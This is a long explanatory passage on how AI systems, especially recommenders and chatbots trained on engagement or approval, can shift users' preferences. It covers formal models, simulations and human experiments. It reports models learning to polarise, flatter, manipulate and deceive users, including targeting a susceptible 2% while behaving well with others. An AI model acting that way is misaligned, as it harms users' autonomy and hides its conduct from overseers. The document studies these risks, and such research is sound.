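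Under a reversibility condition, the films would be permissible if Walter could get his old taste for cigarettes back. But if the decision to reverse the change is left to him, he may never make it, because after the films he may not want to like cigarettes again. The service could partly fix this by letting the effect wear off after a few months unless he asked for more. It could also remind him of what he used to say about smoking. Tobacco companies would find the condition harder to meet, because quitting smoking is often much harder than starting again.

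If the service relied on competing influences, it could show the films without asking Walter, as long as he also had friends who smoked, newspapers that attacked the campaign, and perhaps a doctor who thought he should be left alone. These influences have to disagree about smoking itself. Skinner once noted that rival cigarette brands largely cancel out each other's advertising about which brand to buy. They don't cancel out the message that smoking is pleasant. Competition also matters less if one side is far more effective, so having many friends wouldn't help Walter if the films worked whatever his friends said.

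If accountability were the test, the films would be allowed as long as a named official had to defend them to an independent body that could stop the films and compensate anyone harmed. This answers Skinner's complaint about teachers and therapists who influence people and then disclaim responsibility. But the body has to include people the films haven't changed, or it will approve of the films for the same reason Walter does. Even a well-run body could authorise the service to override Walter, so accountability is better as a check on how a power is used than as a reason to grant it.

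Consent is therefore the condition most likely to be necessary when the aim is to change an adult's ends for his own good. The other conditions make the service less likely to obtain consent by trickery or abuse it later. If consent is required, the service may still tell Walter the truth about smoking, argue with him, and offer him the films every year. It may also stop him smoking in a crowded ward, since that protects other patients.

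The rule is too strict for influences that reach everybody at once, because a health service can't ask each passer-by to approve a poster. For such influences, the service has to depend on publicity, competition and accountability, and should use only methods that people can easily ignore, as Walter can if he walks past a poster every day for years and goes on smoking.

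## Why would an AI system trained to satisfy people change them?

Unlike the health service in Walter's case, which set out to change him, an AI system can change people without anyone having decided that it should. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how this could happen with software trained to select social media posts that get clicks. The software can get more clicks by working out what each person likes, or by making people more predictable. Russell thinks that software with a long-term objective will learn to make people more predictable.

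Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that is rewarded for each one it satisfies can gain by replacing a hard preference with an easy one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes might suit a recommender better: there may be more content for them, and people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. Suppose a site has 50,000 cookery videos and 200 about opera. A viewer who is mildly interested in both would click more if they became a cookery fanatic.

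An AI system can change people's preferences without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train a system for long-term results, the system tries actions and gradually repeats the ones that led to higher scores. If a run of knife-skills videos in March makes a viewer keener on cookery, and she clicks more in April, training makes the system more likely to recommend such videos, just as it would if they had suited her existing tastes. Quanta Magazine describes a researcher who found that YouTube followed videos about jogging with videos about ultramarathons, and adds that the site's engineers probably never meant to radicalise anyone. Her account is evidence of what the site recommended, but it doesn't show that any joggers took up ultramarathons.

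Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to realise people's preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. This would help with a badly chosen goal such as clicks, because an uncertain machine has a reason to ask before it acts. But a machine could also realise people's preferences by making them easier to satisfy, like the fox's, and uncertainty about what people want doesn't rule that out. Russell lists removing this incentive among the problems still to solve.

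### A model of a changeable person

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues published a formal model of the problem that other researchers have since built on. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the system receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes total reward over some number of steps. The reward function R stays the same throughout.

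The 2024 model adds a variable θ for the person's current frame of mind and gives each θ its own reward function. What happens next depends on

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given where both are now and what the system does. Because a appears in this formula, the system's actions can change how the person will judge its later actions. One action can also have several scores, depending on which θ does the judging, and the model leaves open which one should.

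θ covers more than preferences. It includes anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs and moods, so the news that made Nora switch from tea to coffee could show up as a change in θ. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call a change of belief a change in what someone wants. Their defence is that current methods of learning rewards from people's behaviour can't separate the two. Kanwal and Tran give beliefs a variable of their own in their later version. They add another for the way a system presents its options, which designers control even if training determines everything else. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from a single user to a population whose norms are shifting.

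To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say compared with what. Carroll and colleagues compare it with a policy of doing nothing. A policy π influences a person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing)

A system's policy influences a person if the person's frame of mind is likely to develop differently with the system than without it. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This is a broad definition, since it also counts changes that are only side effects of something else the system does.

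The definition doesn't count influence as bad, either. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A recipe app that got him to like them would be influencing him, and he would be grateful. The model can't directly express that wish, because people in it score actions and can't separately score changes in their preferences.

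"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a system that always has to show something. In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to stand in for having no recommender. In one example from the 2024 paper, they instead treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Whether a given recommender counts as influencing anyone can depend on which default the researcher picks.

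### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, or keeps him one. Leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary self. Both Bobs have firm views about what the system should do:

| Judged by | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
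| Bob the believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob's preferences at each step determine the score for that step. He starts out as his ordinary self, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. By the second step he is a believer, and each further theory scores +100. Over two steps, influencing him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. So if the system adds up the scores over three or more steps, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

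This way of scoring sounds reasonable, since it requires only that Bob be satisfied at every moment. It also results from treating Bob's frame of mind as just another part of the world and adding up his satisfaction as usual.

Scoring the first step at −1,000, to reflect how much ordinary Bob might hate the idea, only delays the point at which influence produces a higher total score, from the third step to the thirteenth. Ordinary Bob could name a larger penalty for each extra step, but the believer could respond with a larger reward, and this could continue indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

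A better reply is that nobody should add the two Bobs' scores together, because, like the scores of Hana's two selves, they may not be on the same scale. Adding scores across selves can lead a system to do what no version of the person wants. Carroll and colleagues show this with a purely numerical example, which can be illustrated with a games app. Suppose the app can make a player excitable, and she scores everything 20 points higher when she is. In her normal mood, she gives the app 5 points for leaving her alone and 0 for winding her up. When she is excitable, she gives it 25 and 20. In either mood, she would rather the app left her alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while winding her up twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

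Bob's numbers also fit a more appealing case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her there. She rates a nudge −100 when tired and +100 when energised, and the other numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no formula based only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases. That doesn't make real-time scoring acceptable, but it means the problem with Bob's system can't be only that it changed him.

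### Scoring by first or last preferences

An obvious fix is to score the system's actions by what the person wanted at the start, so that it gets no credit for satisfying preferences the person develops later. Alice, another of the paper's characters, has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Scoring by her initial preferences makes the assistant refuse, as she originally asked.

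If the system first learns what Bob wants while he is his ordinary self, this rule also protects him. But if he is already a believer by then, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to lose interest, its best policy is to draw him back in, whatever he now says he wants. This is called preference lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will say that he wants more.

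Lock-in can be harmful even in cases less dramatic than a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that first learns the preferences of its user, Charlie, when he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. If it is trained to satisfy those preferences, it would encourage the unhealthy thinking, even if Charlie would have come to question it on his own.

The rule also doesn't stop a system from changing people. Parfit's would-be poet gets the life he first wanted and then hates it. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, would like to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. A system trying to get him to two units does best by worrying him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which scores 0 by his original standard, the highest possible score. By his new standard he scores −5, worse than the −1 he started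 with, because he is anxious and still falls short.

Carroll and colleagues also use a cooking game to compare initial and moment-by-moment scoring. A robot and a person make onion soup together, and each soup needs three onions but only one plate delivery. The person gets extra points for doing whichever job she likes, and she comes to like whatever job she does. At first she cares only about delivering plates. A robot that scores each moment by her current preferences has a reason to block the plates until she switches to onions, since she will have three times as many chances to do a job she likes. A robot that scores by her initial preferences has a reason to keep her away from the onions, in case she comes to like them. It would do better to block her even when she is passing the onions with empty hands and could raise the team's score by adding one to the pot.

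The last option is to score the whole sequence by what the person wants at the end. This also has some appeal, because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But the total then leaves out ordinary Bob's objection. Even over a single step, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, because the step that makes him a believer is scored by what he wants as a believer. Over three steps, the scores are 300 and 30. Alice's assistant would score well by soothing her worries about her health, because she could then eat badly with a clear conscience and be truly satisfied. Hana gave the council the same kind of approval after it had changed her, but here a training process selects for it.

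### Which real systems fit?

Engineers don't usually choose between Bob's earlier and later preferences. They choose a training method, and the method settles the matter for them.

| Whose preferences count | Best policy if Bob starts as his ordinary self | Best policy if he starts as a believer | Training that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, given three steps or more | Keep him a believer | Recommenders trained on long-run clicks |
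| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone | Keep him a believer | A reward model learned once, then used over long interactions |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even in one step | Keep him a believer | Ratings that people give after seeing the result |

The match is closest for recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Training maximises total clicks, and each click comes from the viewer as she is at that moment. The site has no record of what she would have thought in January of the videos she watched in June.

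In reward modelling, developers train a system, such as a language model, on a score learned from people's feedback. If they learn that score from Charlie at the start and then train the chatbot over long simulated conversations, they score it by his initial preferences. Asking more people, or asking later, raises a different problem, because feedback shifts even when nobody is trying to shift it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral judgements changed over time in several ways, some of which may have been real reconsideration, and that an AI's performance varied significantly between categories of participant.

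Training a language model on human ratings is harder to classify. A rater judges each answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced her. On this reading, the method scores answers by her final preferences, and an answer could win by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding what is missing. But if each answer is treated as a single step, training counts only the next step and ignores the rest of the conversation. Carroll and colleagues accept both readings. In either case, the person whose reaction counts during training is usually a paid rater and not the eventual user, so the incentive is to influence the rater. What works on raters may or may not also change users.

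All these matches depend on the simplifying assumptions that the system can tell a person's frame of mind from what it observes, that people in the same frame of mind change in the same way, and that training covers the situations users will be in. Real training data break all three assumptions to some extent, so a learned score is more like a blend of many people's judgements in many moods. Carroll and colleagues expect such a blend to reward undesirable influence too, since it would strike the right balance between earlier and later selves only by luck. That is a sensible guess, but the model doesn't prove it.

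The model also leaves out the profit motive. The designers in these examples are all trying to please the user, and the incentive to change the user's preferences still arises. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a further reason not to remove that incentive.

### Looking less far ahead

If influencing Bob benefits his system only from the third step onward, engineers could train the system to count just two steps. The number of steps a system takes into account is its planning horizon, and some researchers have recommended keeping it short. A short horizon removes some kinds of influence. A system that counts two steps can't discover a strategy that takes five, and it won't accept a worse result now for a benefit that arrives after those two steps.

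But a system with a short horizon can also overlook the later losses its influence causes, as clickbait shows. Suppose an honest news story earns a site 5 points. A misleading headline earns 8, but the reader feels cheated and trusts the site less, so the next story earns only 1. A system that counts only the current story's points picks the misleading headline whenever the reader trusts the site. A system that counts two stories gets 8 + 1 = 9 points if it starts with clickbait and 5 + 8 = 13 if it starts with honest news and then uses clickbait, so it starts with the news. If it makes a new two-story plan after every story, it postpones the clickbait each time and never uses it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

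A longer horizon may fix clickbait but introduce a worse problem, because it gives the system time to form habits that keep people coming back for months. An influence can also be optimal only within a certain range of horizons. In one example in the 2024 paper, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not optimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and not optimal from sixteen onwards. So an engineer can't know whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon without knowing which influences are available and how each one affects reward over time.

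Carroll and colleagues prove that, in one class of cases, long enough horizons always favour influence. The cases are simple. There are finitely many situations, nothing happens by chance, and the person has only two possible reward functions, an original and a changed one. The system can bring about the change, and nothing can undo it. Each moment is scored by the person's preferences at that moment. Write r̄ for the average score per step in the very long run. If there is some policy π for which

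r̄(π, after the change) − max r̄(any policy that never causes the change) > ε

for some positive ε, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies influence the person.

The proof is a more careful version of the calculation for Bob. With finitely many situations and no randomness, any fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle, so it has a definite long-run average. Reaching the point of change takes a fixed number of steps and incurs a fixed loss. After that, the system gains more than ε per step on average compared with any policy that leaves the person alone, so over h steps the gain grows roughly as εh and eventually exceeds any fixed loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same reasoning explains his case. The system gets 100 points a step when he is a believer, compared with 10 otherwise, so the gain soon outweighs the initial loss.

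The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, or whether any actual system would find the strategy. It also applies to changes that people would welcome. Callard's music student would meet its condition if classical music gave her more pleasure per evening than whatever she listened to before. The theorem also requires the averages to differ. If they are equal, influence may be the best policy for every odd horizon and no even one, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues construct to show this.

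Engineers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the viewer would go on watching in that session. It appears to plan only one video ahead, but the predicted time depends on everything the viewer watches afterward in the session. Suppose the site repeatedly retrains the recommender on the viewing that its own choices produced. Each round improves the predictions for the current way of choosing, then uses them to improve the choices. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a standard procedure in reinforcement learning, and that with accurate enough predictions it ends at the policy that maximizes viewing time over the whole session. Real predictions are much less accurate, and audiences change in the meantime, so nobody knows how closely such a site approaches the long-run optimum.

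### Simulated users

Before the 2024 model appeared, several groups had shown in simulations that ordinary training methods can find these strategies. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) start with a system that predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. They think the second method is sometimes acceptable. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake. In news recommendation, they regard it as a form of cheating because the system changes the task instead of doing it.

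One test checks whether a system that is meant to consider only the present will keep doing so. A program repeatedly chooses between "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point on the next move. A program that counts only the current move should therefore always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up points now for a better position later, much as a recommender would if it sacrificed clicks today to change a viewer's tastes.

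Programs trained with a simple, standard method almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. Each program still learned only from its current score, but those that had happened to cooperate earlier were now in a better position, so they were more likely to be copied. A different learning method, which didn't copy programs, also went wrong in three runs out of five, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Nobody had changed how the programs were scored in any of these tests, so checking what a system is rewarded for would not have revealed the problem.

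They got a similar result with a simulated news site, in 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matching trials without it. By design, readers became more interested in the topic of whatever story the site put at the top, and used the site less if the top stories bored them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training. In this simulation at least, a recommender had to be fairly accurate before changing its readers improved its results.

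In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that are meant to plan ahead. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions as part of a policy for keeping them engaged. To explain why this is possible, they describe two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because her friends are in the cover photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, but an article on national politics will probably appeal only to the first. People's next clicks therefore depend on interests that the system can't observe but can change through its recommendations.

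Their simulated recommender used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to choose political content. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because later ones that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably. The paper uses "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so the simulated users might have changed what they wanted or only what they believed. Either change would make the later recommendations more successful.

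In 2022, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes changed according to an existing theory of preference change. They compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with one that considered only the next choice. The long-term recommender drove users' tastes towards a single point, and the short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On a measure of unwanted change, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which in turn did 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for such changes. Considering only the next choice therefore reduced the recommender's influence on tastes but left much of it in place.

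All three studies used simulated users designed to change in response to what a system shows them. The results are good evidence that standard methods will exploit changeable users if there are any, but they can't show how changeable real people are. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice.

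## Do AI systems change what people want in practice?

Simulated users change because somebody programmed them to, but researchers have also run experiments on tens of thousands of real people, mostly with chatbots and social media feeds. There is now good evidence that AI systems can influence what people choose and think. There is little evidence about lasting preferences, because most of the experiments measured a single choice or an attitude within minutes of the conversation. Few followed anyone for more than a month, and hardly any checked whether a new preference lasted after people stopped using the system that produced it.

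### Choosing with a dishonest adviser

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI adviser could talk people into a bad choice. Each of 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions, either about money or about emotional problems. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying far more than necessary or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the adviser, and rated them again. One group's adviser tried to help, a second group's was secretly instructed to promote a harmful option, and a third group's had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics.

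In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time with either dishonest adviser and 13% of the time with the honest one. In the decisions about money, they switched about 60% of the time with the dishonest advisers. The paper gives the honest adviser's figure for these decisions as 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, so a company wouldn't need to know any psychology to steer people toward harmful choices. At least three-quarters of participants described the dishonest advisers as helpful.

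These models were instructed to manipulate, so the experiment suggests what a dishonest company could do rather than what ordinary assistants do. It is also better evidence about beliefs than about preferences. Someone who picks an expensive subscription because the adviser praised it probably still wants good value, just as the letting company's tenants still wanted a cheap flat. Because every participant had an adviser, the experiment doesn't show how many would have switched just by thinking about the options again.

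### Political persuasion

The largest experiments are on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The models were instructed to persuade each participant on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so participants weren't just giving polite answers.

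The models used eight strategies, assigned at random. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

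If the facts were true and relevant, it is hard to see an objection. Learning that a policy costs less than you thought is a good reason to support it, and in Jeffrey's terms it changes P but not u. But Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Some participants probably changed their minds because of false claims. They have a serious complaint, but a correction might resolve it, whereas a correction would not resolve Sally's complaint against the psychologists.

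*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI model using the fact-heavy strategy with human persuaders. Randomly chosen members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and the AI shifted them by 8.2 points more. The researchers then held a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public. Those selected shifted opinions by 7.2 points, and the AI shifted them by 5.6 points more. The AI also out-persuaded a group of experts that included coached elite debaters.

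A chatbot that isn't instructed to persuade may have much less effect. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compared people who used a chatbot to learn about a debated topic with people who used a search engine. Both groups gained about the same number of new arguments, 2.8 and 2.6 on average, and 66.3% of the chatbot users didn't change their attitude. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the persuasion experiments, which used different topics and measures, but they suggest that a chatbot's effect depends a good deal on its instructions.

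### Suggestions while writing

An AI system can also influence opinions without arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, whose suggestions for continuing each sentence secretly favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

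One explanation is that people inferred their opinion from what they had just written, like the holidaymaker who books Portugal and concludes that she prefers it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which attitudes on subjects such as the death penalty again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. If so, reading the suggestions may be enough to change people's attitudes.

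Most people didn't notice the bias. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants whose opinion matched the assistant's suggestions said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion differed. According to The Transmitter, neither warning participants beforehand nor telling them the truth afterwards made a difference in the newer experiments. The fact that telling them afterwards didn't help is a difficulty for Colburn's account of covert influence, which implies that the influence should stop explaining the attitude once the person knows about it. Perhaps participants had found other reasons for their new opinion by then, as some of the cinema audience might find other reasons to want ice cream.

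Warnings seem to help with some tasks. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people making medical decisions followed fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions, and picked up less of its bias, when the warning emphasised the risk of error. People may find it easier to resist a suggestion that could be proved wrong than one about the death penalty, where there is no answer to check.

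### Social media feeds

Feed experiments last longer than most chatbot experiments and take place on platforms that people already use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either its algorithmic feed or a feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The experiment ran for seven weeks in 2023, and the main sample was the 4,965 people who finished.

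About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Among them, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other.

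Gauthier and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the lopsided result. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This also makes a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election less reassuring. That study found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. But its users had already spent years with the algorithm, so removing it doesn't show what they would have been like if they had never had it, which is what an inaction baseline is supposed to measure.

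Putting immigration above health care is a preference, so this experiment comes closer than most to testing whether AI systems change what people want. But users may have ranked immigration higher because posts convinced them that the situation had got worse, which would be a change in belief. The estimates are also imprecise, and the effect on priorities could plausibly be anywhere from under one point to almost nine. People who had turned off X's default feed may not be typical.

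Other researchers have tried to use feeds to improve people's attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, got 9,386 people to install a browser extension that could rearrange what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension gave most of them one of five alternative feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One feed promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the five feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

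That effect is tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations on the wider index of hostility between parties, although the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 degrees a year. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used X on a phone still saw the ordinary feed. A platform that changed its own algorithm might have more influence.

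Stray and colleagues note that four changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds, including removing political adverts and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments don't support the idea that feeds can readily reshape people's politics within a few months. They can't rule out a larger effect over ten years, or on somebody who joins at thirteen.

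### Preferring a chatbot that agrees

A system can also affect how much people want the system itself. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with an agreeable model made them less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. They also became more convinced that they were right, and they preferred the agreeable model, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

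Chatbots' agreement also affects people's views outside personal disputes. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political topics in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that truthfulness is one of the qualities people mention most often when researchers ask what they want from AI. They don't usually ask for flattery. But if they prefer an agreeable chatbot when they use one, that doesn't show that the chatbot changed them. They may have liked agreement all along, even if they also wanted the truth.

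Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for a change over time by assigning 1,364 Americans to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People normally preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the agreeable chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to turn to it as to friends and family.

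They also reported being less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they didn't spend less time with other people. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation. Feeling understood by the chatbot explained much of the shift in where they wanted to turn for advice, but feeling more certain of their opinions did not. That shift is a modest change in an actual preference, the ranking of one source of advice above another, but it was self-reported in a survey, and nobody knows whether it lasted after people stopped using the chatbot.

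In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. Some people who prefer the agreeable chatbot may know that they are giving up some objectivity. Sinan Aral's group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete, and is testing whether developers could adjust the level of sycophancy to suit different users.

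### Wanting without liking

The best evidence that people can come to want an AI system they don't especially enjoy is a trial of companion chatbots. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because a person can have one without the other, most obviously in addiction. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same model by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant.

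In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the difference fell to 4 points by the twentieth session as the novelty wore off. Attachment, however, grew. People were about 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended than when conversations with the cold ones did, and this sadness grew faster over the month with the warm versions. At the end, users of the warm versions were also 5.8 points keener than users of the cold ones to seek AI companionship in future, after accounting for how keen they had been at the start. In a parallel trial in which people had only one conversation, there was no detectable difference a month later.

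Wanting and liking diverged on average, but Kirk and colleagues classified only 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Warmth can't explain most of these cases, because the warm versions produced only one more case for every 23 people than the cold ones. The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without craving it.

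Nearly all these measures are self-reported. In one exception, participants could give up some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after one conversation, although Kirk and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Overall, participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones.

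The month of conversations with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect, good or bad, on people's emotional or social health. It is therefore hard to argue that people learned from experience to want AI companionship more, as Callard's student learns to hear what is in the music. For a user who wishes she could stop, the stronger desire is closer to the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But many users may not want to stop, and a harmless habit they are content with is not a serious problem. The effects on desire for AI companionship were largest with a moderately warm version, which was closer than any other to the typical model released in 2025.

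People's existing preferences also affect how they experience a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people rated AI support above human support mainly if they already preferred AI. Yet another AI system rated the replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen them. The study also found that receiving AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

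### Training on users' approval

The warm chatbot made people miss it without being trained to do so. A company that trains models on its users' ratings might unintentionally teach the models to manipulate people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An engineer who tested such a model on a few dozen ordinary users could easily miss the problem.

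Those models are now old, and the users were simulated. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. There is also now some evidence that real users reward the same kind of behaviour as the simulated users did.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They used software that summarises conversations without showing them to human readers. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to leave value judgements to the chatbot, or lead her to act against her own values. In some, the chatbot called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told her what to do about the relationship without asking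 what mattered to her. In others, users had it write complete romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

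Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on such ratings would therefore encourage them, much as the simulated users encouraged manipulation. Training a model to predict what people prefer doesn't reliably prevent this. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which had been given Anthropic-style training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes favoured the more disempowering of two answers.

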